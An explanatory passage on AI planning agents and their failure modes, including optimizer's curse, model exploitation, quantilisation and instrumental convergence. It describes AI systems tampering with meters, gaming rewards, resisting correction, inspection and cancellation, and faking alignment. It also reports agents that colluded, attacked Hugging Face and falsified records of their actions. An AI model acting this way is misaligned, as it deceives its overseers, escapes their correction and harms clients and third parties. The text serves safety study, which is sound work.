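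Arghal and colleagues also used a probe to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from inside their grid-world agent. If that map had been accurate, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from representing the grid inaccurately, although errors by the probe could account for some of the matches. Before the agent began its written reasoning, another probe identified its next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Patching a single layer didn't change the agent's actions, but patching every layer at once did at some points in the text, so the single-layer result doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information.

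None of these experiments covers a plan for a month-long project. Current agents do much of their long-range planning in written reasoning and notes, so an assessor should test those too. For example, the assessor could edit the forecast in the contractor's notes and check whether the agent's choice changes.

### Which goals survive further training

Even if an agent clearly steers by a distant result, the assessor has to find out which result. In training, several features of a good outcome usually appear together, so the agent could have learned to pursue any of them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in mazes where agents had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross.

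Researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each on a second goal, for 108 agents in total. They tested every agent in 276 types of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in a chess rating system. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. If both goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature.

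Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After further training on a black cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 5, because the agent already values crosses. Training adds the other 5 points, split equally between the cross's two features. The final agent therefore prefers a red diamond to a black one, although its most recent goal was black. If the agent had trained on the black cross first, black would have ended at 5 and red at 2.5.

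The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for agents confusing features with each other. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems.

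The testing method is easier to transfer. If the contractor's pay has always risen with the reliability of the ordering system, an assessor can test which one it pursues by offering it a choice between a reliable system and higher pay. The assessor also needs to know about earlier stages of training, because a contractor that first learned to reduce customer complaints might still pursue that goal after months of training on pay.

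## When the chooser exploits the predictor's mistakes

An agent can have the right goal and still choose badly, because its chooser looks for the plan with the highest forecast, and some forecasts are high only by mistake. The more plans the chooser compares, the more of these mistakes it encounters.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would earn 10. The predictor's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The forecasts are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the largest upward error. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan's forecast averages about 17.5, even though the plan would earn 10.

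The gap grows in proportion to the size of the errors and more slowly with the number of plans. The table gives the winner's average forecast when every plan is worth 10.

| Plans compared | Errors of 1 | Errors of 3 | Errors of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 21.6 | 33.1 |

If the plans really are equally good, the result falls short of the forecast, but the planner would have done no better with another plan. The planner does worse when an inflated forecast leads it to pass over a better plan. For example, a contractor who knows that an overhaul earns 12 will turn it down for a plan that is forecast to earn 17.5 but actually earns 10.

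Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average shortfall among equally good options at about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for thirty. The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction to their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

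The standard remedy is to pull each forecast towards what similar plans usually earn, and to pull unreliable forecasts further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, as did a similar paper a year later. Suppose plans' true values vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and forecast errors still have a standard deviation of 3. Then, on average, 4²/(4² + 3²), or 64%, of the amount by which a forecast exceeds 10 reflects the plan's true value, and the rest is error. The highest forecast among 100 plans averages 22.5, and the plan chosen earns about 18, so searching gains about 8 over an average plan instead of the forecast 12.5.

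This correction lowers expectations, but it changes which plan the agent chooses only when some forecasts are more reliable than others. For example, an unfamiliar plan with a forecast of 20 and a typical error of 8 drops to 12, while a familiar plan with a forecast of 16 and a typical error of 2 drops only to 14.8, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. The agent will therefore pass over some unfamiliar plans that are better. It also needs to know how unreliable each forecast is, which is hardest to judge for unfamiliar plans.

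### Searching harder and doing worse

A learned world model's errors cluster in particular situations rather than being independent noise, and a planner that keeps refining its best candidates can move steadily towards those situations. This is called *model exploitation*, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of search. In the Wall task, the agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner refines its candidates in batches, as the V-JEPA 2 planner did, trying 300 action sequences per round. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted result kept improving. The plans from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that a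 plan from an earlier round had solved.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, so the model predicted only half the distance an action would move it. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. Early in the search, at round 10, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20, only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

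The problem doesn't affect every planner. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while the other six lost at most 8%. Builders can't tell from the predictions which plans will fail, because the search has already selected plans whose predictions look good. Tian and colleagues suggest carrying out the plan from every round on about 50 problems before relying on a planner.

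They also compared several remedies on Wall and on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. These are success rates without replanning.

| | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 39% | 64% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% | 68% |
| Keeping each action within the range seen in training | 52% | 61% |
| Penalising disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |
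| Retraining on corrected data | 82% | – |

The *round-trip check* uses a small extra network to infer, from two consecutive predicted states, what the actions between them added up to. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time, but it can hurt a planner that was working well. In one object-pushing task, success fell from 67% to 52%.

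Replanning also helps when the agent can still undo its early choices. When the ordinary planner planned a second time and used shorter searches, it reached 88% on Wall, almost the same as with the check.

Better models reduce exploitation but can't rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when an agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies, almost any imperfect world model ranks some pair of them in the wrong order, even among policies that are close to the best. Many of these reversals are tiny, so the paper also works out how large they can get. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model never puts more than 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The last column of the table gives the largest margin by which the model can rate one policy above another that is actually better by the same margin.

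| Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Highest possible return | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 500 |

These are worst cases. As a rule of thumb, reversals stay below ε if the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest share of probability the model assigns to wrong next states. Doubling the safe horizon therefore requires cutting δ to a quarter.

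### Aiming for states that can't be reached

A planner that uses a generative model to propose subgoals can also choose ones that are impossible to reach. If the contractor has deleted the old database, for example, a plan that starts by restoring it will fail, however good the later stages look.

In a doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) treats such plans as a safety risk as well as a cause of poor performance. The experiments (also reported in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) used a game on a 12 × 12 grid in which the player must avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The player can't drop either item, so after picking up the sword it can never return to a state without one. Agents trained on 50 maps and then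 played new ones, with 20 training runs for each version.

About 3% of the generated targets were states that could never occur, and another 5% were real states that the agent couldn't reach from its current one. A planner considers many targets, so even these low rates matter. If each target has an 8% chance of being unreachable, a set of 12 contains at least one unreachable target 63% of the time. The planner may then favour that target because it looks like a short cut to the goal. One of the planners tested, LEAP, builds a single chain of subgoals, so one unreachable subgoal can ruin the whole plan. LEAP failed so often on the larger sword-and-shield maps that Zhao reported results from 8 × 8 maps instead.

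The remedy is a *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to target g, and s′ is the next state. The count is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. As in TD learning, training moves the estimate for s toward one plus the estimate for s′. If the target is unreachable, the count never gets to 0, so the estimate keeps rising and the planner learns to reject the target.

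The evaluator also has to train on impossible targets, which never appear among the states that the agent went on to reach. So only half of its training targets came from the same episode, with a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. With this evaluator, both LEAP and a second planner, Skipper, pursued unreachable targets less often and did better on new maps.

Checking the targets takes extra computation, and the evaluator can also make mistakes. If it rejects a reachable target, the agent may turn to a riskier one. If it rejects all of them, the agent has to request new targets or explore at random. Zhao tested the method only in small grid worlds and didn't have enough computing power to get results with Dreamer.

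### Records that reflect people's reasons

A forecast that fits the records perfectly can still lead to a bad decision. The records describe what happened after people chose an action for their own reasons, and those outcomes may differ from what the action would cause if an agent chose it.

Suppose overhauls are now slightly worse than quick fixes, and a builder has records of 200 contracts. Half of the shops had simple systems and half had tangled ones. Engineers could tell the two kinds apart by reading the code and mostly overhauled the simple ones, but nobody recorded which kind each shop had.

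| | Simple systems | Tangled systems | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 80 contracts, earning 12 each | 20 contracts, earning 4 each | 10.4 |
| Quick fix | 20 contracts, earning 13 each | 80 contracts, earning 5 each | 6.6 |

A predictor trained on these records will correctly forecast 10.4 for a system that an engineer chose to overhaul. But if an agent relies on that forecast and overhauls every system, it will average only 8, while quick fixes would have averaged 9. The overhaul looked better because engineers used it on easier systems. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and more records of the same kind won't fix it.

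*Embedded Agency* (2019) counts failures like this as one of four forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. In this "causal" form, the agent acts on something that was only correlated with success. The winner's inflated forecast is an example of the "regressional" form. In the third form, the measure stops working for extreme plans, and in the fourth, adversaries manipulate it.

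If the builder recorded how tangled each system was, the predictor could compare equally tangled systems. But the builder would first have to know that tangledness matters. A randomised experiment works without that knowledge, because the agent flips a coin to decide whether to do an overhaul on each contract, so simple and tangled systems are equally likely to get one.

In this example, income varies so much between shops that the experiment would need about 400 contracts to detect the difference of 1 with reasonable confidence. The 200 overhauls among them would reduce income by 200. An agent that completes thirteen contracts a year would need more than 30 years, so the builder would have to run the experiment in many shops at once. Real experiments on long-term results therefore bring back the delay that learned forecasts were supposed to avoid. Randomising shorter steps is quicker, but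 the builder then has to rely on a model to link them to the final result.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that a shop will close. The shop's suppliers read the forecast and demand cash if p is high, so the actual chance of closure rises with p and equals 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecaster's penalty is the Brier score, (p − outcome)².

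| Forecast | Actual chance of closure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is accurate, and it gets the worst score. A forecaster trained on this score would learn to make the outcome more predictable, and could do that equally well by saving the shop or by ruining it.

Choosing between options creates a similar incentive. Suppose an overhaul has a 60% chance of satisfying the client and a quick fix has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the client chooses the overhaul and the average penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster instead gives the overhaul a 5% chance, the client chooses the quick fix, and nobody finds out that the forecast for the overhaul was wrong. The average penalty is then only 0.09, because the quick fix is easier to predict.

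There are several proposals for changing the scoring:

- **Hide some forecasts.** The developers pick some forecasts at random, show them to nobody and score only those. The forecaster can't improve its score by influencing people, but its answers describe a world in which nobody reads the forecast.
- **Sometimes choose at random.** The client gives every option some chance of being chosen, and the developers divide the penalty for the chosen option by that chance. The average penalty then counts every option equally, whatever the client prefers, so honesty scores best. But the client must sometimes take a bad option, and the scores become very noisy. An option chosen 1% of the time has its penalty multiplied by 100.
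- **Score two forecasters against each other.** Each is rewarded for beating the other's score on the option that the client takes. If one is honest and well informed, the other can't gain by steering the client towards an easier prediction, because both would benefit equally. This works less well if the two know different things or cooperate.

An agent's own forecasts can also prevent it from learning. If its value function underestimates the overhaul, the agent never tries it and never discovers the mistake. The agent is more likely to correct an overestimate, because it tries the overhaul and sees the result.

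### Penalising uncertainty

One defence against overestimates is to train several predictors and penalise plans for which their forecasts differ. Suppose five predictors forecast 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13 for an overhaul, and 3, 5, 20, 22 and 25 for an untested trick. The trick has the higher average, 15 to 12. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the overhaul scores 11.4 and the trick 5.9, so the planner chooses the overhaul. If the overhaul then earns 12 and the trick would have earned 20, the planner earns 8 less than it could have.

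MOReL, a 2020 method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, goes further by stopping any imagined plan that enters a part of the world model that is too uncertain. The plan then can't collect any rewards predicted beyond that point.

Disagreement between the predictors is useful only if they make different mistakes. If they all train on the confounded contract records, they will all forecast 10.4 for an overhaul. Shared data may also explain why this penalty helped less on Wall than correcting the data did.

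An agent can also stay close to actions that people have already tried. Dreamer 4 did this through a penalty for departing from the human players' behaviour. This keeps the agent where the predictor has the most data, but limits how far it can improve on those people. It isn't a complete defence either, because a plan can combine normal actions in unusual ways, as nearly all the actions in the failed plans on Cube were within the normal range. Nor does it remove confounding, since overhauls are familiar actions.

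Pessimism also makes it harder to learn, because it keeps the agent away from uncertain situations. Methods such as R-Max send the agent towards those situations so that it collects the missing data. A builder can use such a method in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and switch to a pessimistic planner for real work. If the agent can learn only on a client's live system, the builder has to decide how much harm to risk in each experiment.

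### Quantilisation

Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Jessica Taylor of the AI safety organisation MIRI proposed one such method, *quantilisation*, for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A *quantiliser* starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those that competent people would choose. It ranks them by forecast and picks at random from the top fraction q, choosing each plan with probability proportional to how common it is. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the plan with the best forecast among those that people might choose.

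This rule makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. So if the ordinary plans cause an average hidden harm of k, the quantiliser's plans cause at most k/q on average. The table applies this bound to the earlier example, with k = 0.1. In that example, the true values had a standard deviation of 4 and the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 3.

| Fraction q | Average forecast | Average earnings before hidden costs | Largest average hidden cost |
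|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 10 |

Moving from the top 1% to the top 10% reduces earnings by 2.9 but cuts the largest possible hidden cost by 9. Picking the best-looking of 100 plans drawn at random from the ordinary ones has the same limit on hidden cost as q = 0.01. A planner that keeps refining its candidates has no such limit, because it can reach plans that people would almost never choose.

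*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on hidden benefits being limited. Suppose half of the ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the half with the highest forecasts is the harmful half, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 loses 100 every time, while imitation would lose nothing on average.

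Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning made it fall over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car in a valley and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of examples and could only approximate the quantiliser rule.

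If an agent picks from the top 10% separately at each step of a ten-step task, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely, so the agent has to apply the limit to the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

*Embedded Agency* raises the harder question of where a trusted set of ordinary plans would come from. People have written many one-week repair plans, but few detailed plans for running a company over ten years. Even when such a set exists, its highest-scoring plans may be the harmful ones.

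*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the significant loss of performance from restricting the agent's planning everywhere. That objection is strongest when the agent needs to find plans much better than people's. For routine work that people already do well, a plan from the top 10% of theirs may be good enough.

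## When the agent predicts well and pursues the wrong result

A planner can also do harm when its forecasts are correct. If it pursues something other than what its builders wanted, better predictions make it more effective at achieving the wrong result. Penalising uncertain plans doesn't help, because the predictions are already correct.

### Altering the meter

Suppose the client pays the contractor according to a meter that records how well the ordering system runs. The contractor could also spend week 1 altering the meter so that it shows excellent service from week 2 onward while the system stays broken.

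| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Reported total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Overhaul | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Alter the meter | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

A one-week learner leaves the meter alone, because altering it earns nothing in week 1 and the quick fix earns 4. A planner that accurately forecasts four weeks of reported earnings alters the meter, because that gives a reported total of 18, compared with 12 for the overhaul. Even a two-week planner would alter it, since the reported totals by then are 6 for the altered meter, 5 for the quick fix and 4 for the overhaul.

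*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Measurement tampering* is reward hacking that changes the readings people use to judge the results, but not the results themselves.

A less accurate planner might have served the client better. Suppose altering the meter works 90% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. A planner that estimates the chance at 50% calculates an expected value of 9 and chooses the overhaul. With the correct estimate, the expected value is 16.2, so the planner alters the meter and leaves the client 12 worse off than the overhaul would have.

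A short training horizon protects the client only if the rewards also exclude later meter readings. If the client rewards a one-week learner in advance for the earnings the meter is forecast to report, the learner gets 18 immediately for altering the meter. Rewarding predicted consequences instead of actual ones creates this danger, which MONA tries to avoid by having an overseer judge each step.

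### Why different aims can favour the same steps

Even an agent with an accurate meter can have a reason to resist its builders. It will do better at almost any distant aim if it has more resources and if nobody shuts it down or changes its aim. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

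Suppose the client will inspect the meter after week 2 and repair it. Altering the meter then earns only 6 points, so the contractor prefers the overhaul. But if the contractor can give up 1 point to prevent the inspection, altering the meter earns 17. This gives the contractor a reason to prevent the inspection, even though its score doesn't count inspections.

A contractor that wants only to provide good service can have a similar reason to prevent cancellation. If there is a 50% chance that the client will cancel the contract after a week without service, the overhaul's expected value falls from 12 to 6, below the quick fix's 7. If the contractor can make cancellation impossible by giving up 1 point, the overhaul is worth 11. The contractor will then block cancellation even if the client has a good reason to cancel.

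The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent chooses actions for results that come late enough for the extra resources or freedom to be useful. A one-week learner gains nothing from preventing a cancellation in week 2.
- It can foresee this benefit and has some way to obtain it.
- The benefit exceeds the cost, including the risk that people notice and respond. If the client would dismiss any contractor that asked for more access, asking would be a bad plan.
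- The agent's score doesn't already penalise the methods it would use. A large penalty for blocking inspections would work, but only if the evaluator recognised every way of blocking one.
- The agent can still improve its expected score. If it needs only 7 points and is certain to get them, more access is useless to it.

According to the instrumental convergence argument, a distant aim and good forecasts are enough to lead a system to seek power, because power helps it reach the aim. A drive to dominate isn't needed, so the argument applies even if, as Yann LeCun has argued, intelligence doesn't by itself produce one. But the argument doesn't show that training will give a system a distant aim.

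### How late correction can lengthen the horizon

Comments on Barak and Edelman's essay that are usually credited to Paul Christiano describe two ways training on short tasks could produce long-term aims. The first is the earlier example of a company that trains a coding system on quick measurements and later penalises it for manipulating them. The company relies on measurements because it can usually learn more by running the code than by reading it, especially if the AI programs better than its judges.

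But judging by results also rewards code that hides problems, for example by falsifying logs or suppressing complaints. Christiano expected small cases of this to be common and fairly harmless. In 2022, he "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that a significant problem like this would arise soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

If the company trains the AI on tampering that it discovers months later, the AI could learn not to tamper at all, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that the company will eventually discover. Both lessons fit the new training data equally well. An AI that learns the second lesson has to consider consequences months away, although the company only wanted it to do a short task. Christiano compared this to *overfitting*, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule.

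The same thing can happen without training on the discovered cases, if the company stops using the agents it catches. Suppose it has 100 agents. Ninety are careless and tamper whenever it brings a quick reward, five wait for a chance to tamper without being caught, and five never tamper. If each review removes nine-tenths of the careless agents, only about one of them is left after two reviews. Tampering will have almost disappeared, but nearly half of the remaining agents will be waiting for a safe opportunity.

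Ben Edelman's main objection was that companies would have to ignore this problem. Edelman thought even a superhuman AI would find it difficult to hide tampering almost perfectly, so people would notice some of the damage and be alarmed. Edelman also expected companies to take serious steps against tampering because they would bear much of the cost, as they do with dishonest employees or shoddy accounting. Edelman wondered why tampering would cause major problems after AI systems had taken control if it had caused none before, unless the systems were cooperating or didn't mind each other's tampering.

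One commenter replied that AIs wouldn't have to be good at hiding tampering at first. A company can notice a problem and quickly train away the visible cases without fixing the cause, and competition pushes it to do this. Another commenter compared the situation to climate change, where much of the harm falls on people other than the polluters. Edelman agreed that the argument would be convincing if almost all the harm from misaligned AI fell on outsiders, but doubted that it would.

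Boaz Barak suggested separating training from use, so that a deployed system wouldn't receive further rewards for how its code performed. This would remove one way that late discoveries could affect the system's aims. But Christiano had already assumed that the system would keep behaving as it had in training, so a habit of manipulating measurements would remain, and the company would then have a reason to resume training it.

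### Behaving well to protect a distant aim

In Christiano's second mechanism, a system somehow acquires a long-term aim during training. If it understands that training will change it when it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well, because a future version can then keep the aim and pursue it after deployment. This is often called *deceptive alignment*.

Suppose the contractor wants to run as many of the client's systems as possible next year. It chooses the overhaul during training, because a contractor that fails will be retrained and may lose that aim. If it wanted to collect paintings instead, it would have the same reason to choose the overhaul.

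Many long-term aims could therefore produce good performance in training, but few short-term aims would, mainly the aim of getting a good training score. Christiano concluded that training on a short-term score could push a system towards either kind of aim, and that only experiments could show which was more likely. Observing the system's behaviour in training wouldn't show which kind of aim it had, since a system with either kind would do whatever scored best.

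The system only has to understand that performing poorly now could keep it from achieving its aim later, which doesn't require it to be especially good at long-range planning. In 2022, Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would both become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple remedies.

Edelman found the story plausible but speculative, and thought that predictions about which aims training favours would probably be wrong without better theory or closer comparisons with existing systems. Edelman also had more specific objections:

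- If the system stores its goal separately from the part that plans, developers might be able to penalise long-term goals directly. If it doesn't, its behaviour may be a mixture of habits that no single goal describes well.
- A system with the right short-term aim can learn how to score well from all its training episodes. One with an unrelated long-term aim has to work out within each episode that scoring well serves that aim, so it may perform worse.
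- To overturn the essay's claim, deceptive alignment would have to happen extremely consistently, not just occasionally.

The second objection is weaker if a system with a long-term aim can also learn good habits across episodes, without working out its strategy again each time. On the third objection, Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if only some systems were deceptive, but developers might not be able to tell which ones. If systems that simply sought reward kept tampering with measurements, developers might also reject them and keep the deceptive ones.

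Christiano's figures were personal judgements about future systems, not estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In the same discussion, he put the overall risk of catastrophe at roughly 10% to 20%, depending on what it covers.

### Longer episodes and aims beyond them

Carlsmith thinks training on longer tasks makes distant aims only somewhat more likely, and points out that even a month-long episode doesn't reward a system for caring about anything after that month. If the system gives up reward within the episode for some later benefit, training will penalise it, just as it would with a five-minute episode.

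A longer episode can still make a system more dangerous within that limit. A system that pursues only reward before the end of the month has an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of its rewards if the attempt will succeed in three weeks, but a system with five-minute episodes does not.

Carlsmith's clearest reason for expecting aims beyond the episode is that long tasks teach a system to consider distant consequences and predict them better. If a long-term aim needs many such habits to work, a system trained on month-long tasks will already have more of them. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a system trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but finds it hard to justify because a one-month limit doesn't seem any more complicated to learn than a five-minute one.

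A system trained in short episodes can also develop long-term goals if developers reward it for the predicted long-term results of its actions. How far ahead the system learns to look then depends on how far ahead the developers look when they judge those actions.

If the evaluators' judgements are accurate and hard to manipulate, a system that wants the long-term result may get as much reward as one that tries to please the evaluators. But Carlsmith expects forecasts to be worse than actual results at distinguishing between similar long-term aims. For example, a manager may be able to predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also seriously harm outsiders. Someone who waited three years could see whether it had. Training on the manager's judgement may therefore produce a system that wants the company to succeed and doesn't care about the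 harm.

### Judging the future with the present evaluator

One proposed way to prevent measurement tampering is to have the planner predict the future state of the ordering system and score that state with its *present* evaluation function, rather than predict the meter's reading and maximise it. If the function gives no points for a broken system, altering the meter scores 0 regardless of the future reading, so the contractor chooses the overhaul.

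This also removes a reason for the agent to rewrite its own evaluator. Suppose it could install one that always awards 100 points. A planner that maximises future scores would install it, but one that judges predicted outcomes with its present evaluator would give the change no credit, because the ordering system would still be unrepaired.

This works only if the predicted state includes the ordering system's actual condition. If the predictor learned from weekly meter readings alone, it may not separately represent whether customers can place orders. The present function would then add up the predicted readings, "6, 6, 6", to get 18. Better predictions of the readings wouldn't help, because the readings differ from the actual service only when someone has altered the meter.

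The method also protects any mistakes in the present function from correction. Suppose the client later decides that fewer complaints matter more than uptime and wants to change the evaluator. The contractor's present function, which rewards uptime, scores the future at 5 if the contractor accepts the change and 12 if the contractor prevents it. The contractor therefore has a reason to resist the correction. If it used the future evaluator's scores instead, it could accept the change, but it would again have a reason to get an evaluator that gave high scores regardless of its work.

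### Byrnes on LeCun's blueprint

LeCun's proposal for general AI uses a version of the present-evaluator method, because its fixed cost module, the *intrinsic cost*, can score situations that the world model predicts. He suggests costs that resemble hunger, pain and curiosity, and others that reward the agent for being around people, receiving praise and seeing people happy.

Byrnes argues that the first three costs would work against human control. An agent penalized for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people may not recharge it. Removing these costs wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell also benefits from having resources and avoiding shutdown.

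LeCun says little in his paper about how to build the social costs, so Byrnes worked out one possible version. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. Developers would train a model on the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. Byrnes then imagined an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they constantly thank it. The model might give this scene perfect scores for human company, praise and joy, and detect no pain.

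Byrnes doesn't claim the agent would necessarily choose this, but sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. The frozen model could be wrong about scenes unlike those people rated, and the trained critic could be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner would tend to exploit both kinds of error, and Byrnes thinks the obvious ways of penalising unfamiliar plans would also stop the agent from learning and inventing new things.

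One commenter replied that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce one of the errors, but pointed out that people would then have to rate descriptions they couldn't read. The descriptions would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the module that interprets them stayed fixed.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. The controller would track how much each plan depends on social costs and how much on resources, power and curiosity. If a plan depended on resources, power and curiosity much more than is usual in its context, the controller would make the agent reconsider. According to the post, the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it. The post also suggests training parts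 of the critic to judge whether plans follow good ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes replied that even if everyone agreed to use one person's opinions on these subjects, it still wouldn't be clear what code to write.

The objection shows only that LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to make such an agent safe. Byrnes thinks a solution is probably possible, since human brains sometimes produce kindness, but considers it unwise to build the rest of the agent before finding one. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the warning to any artificial general intelligence that chooses its actions mainly through reinforcement learning or model-based planning. It exempts today's language models, which Byrnes thinks still get most of their abilities from imitating people.

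### Reward hacking by language models

Language models already hack their rewards, even if Byrnes is right that imitation makes them less ruthless than other agents. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its rewards in about 1% to 2% of tests, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case of measurement tampering, the model made its program appear extremely fast in a timed test, although the program had done little or none of the required computation.

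METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also found many cases of cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies by July 2026.

The most detailed evidence of reward hacking over many steps comes from that month. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, though they were supposed to work separately, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They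 attribute about 95% of the activity to an unreleased research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the expected answer to any task without doing it. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been intended mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

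The agents were wrong about the check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't included it, and the first method of cheating would have worked. Better prediction might therefore have shortened this incident, but the agents would still have cheated.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed clear interest in altering the evidence of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of some actions. All the false records the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot. The agents' stated reasons were about the automated scorer, and according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

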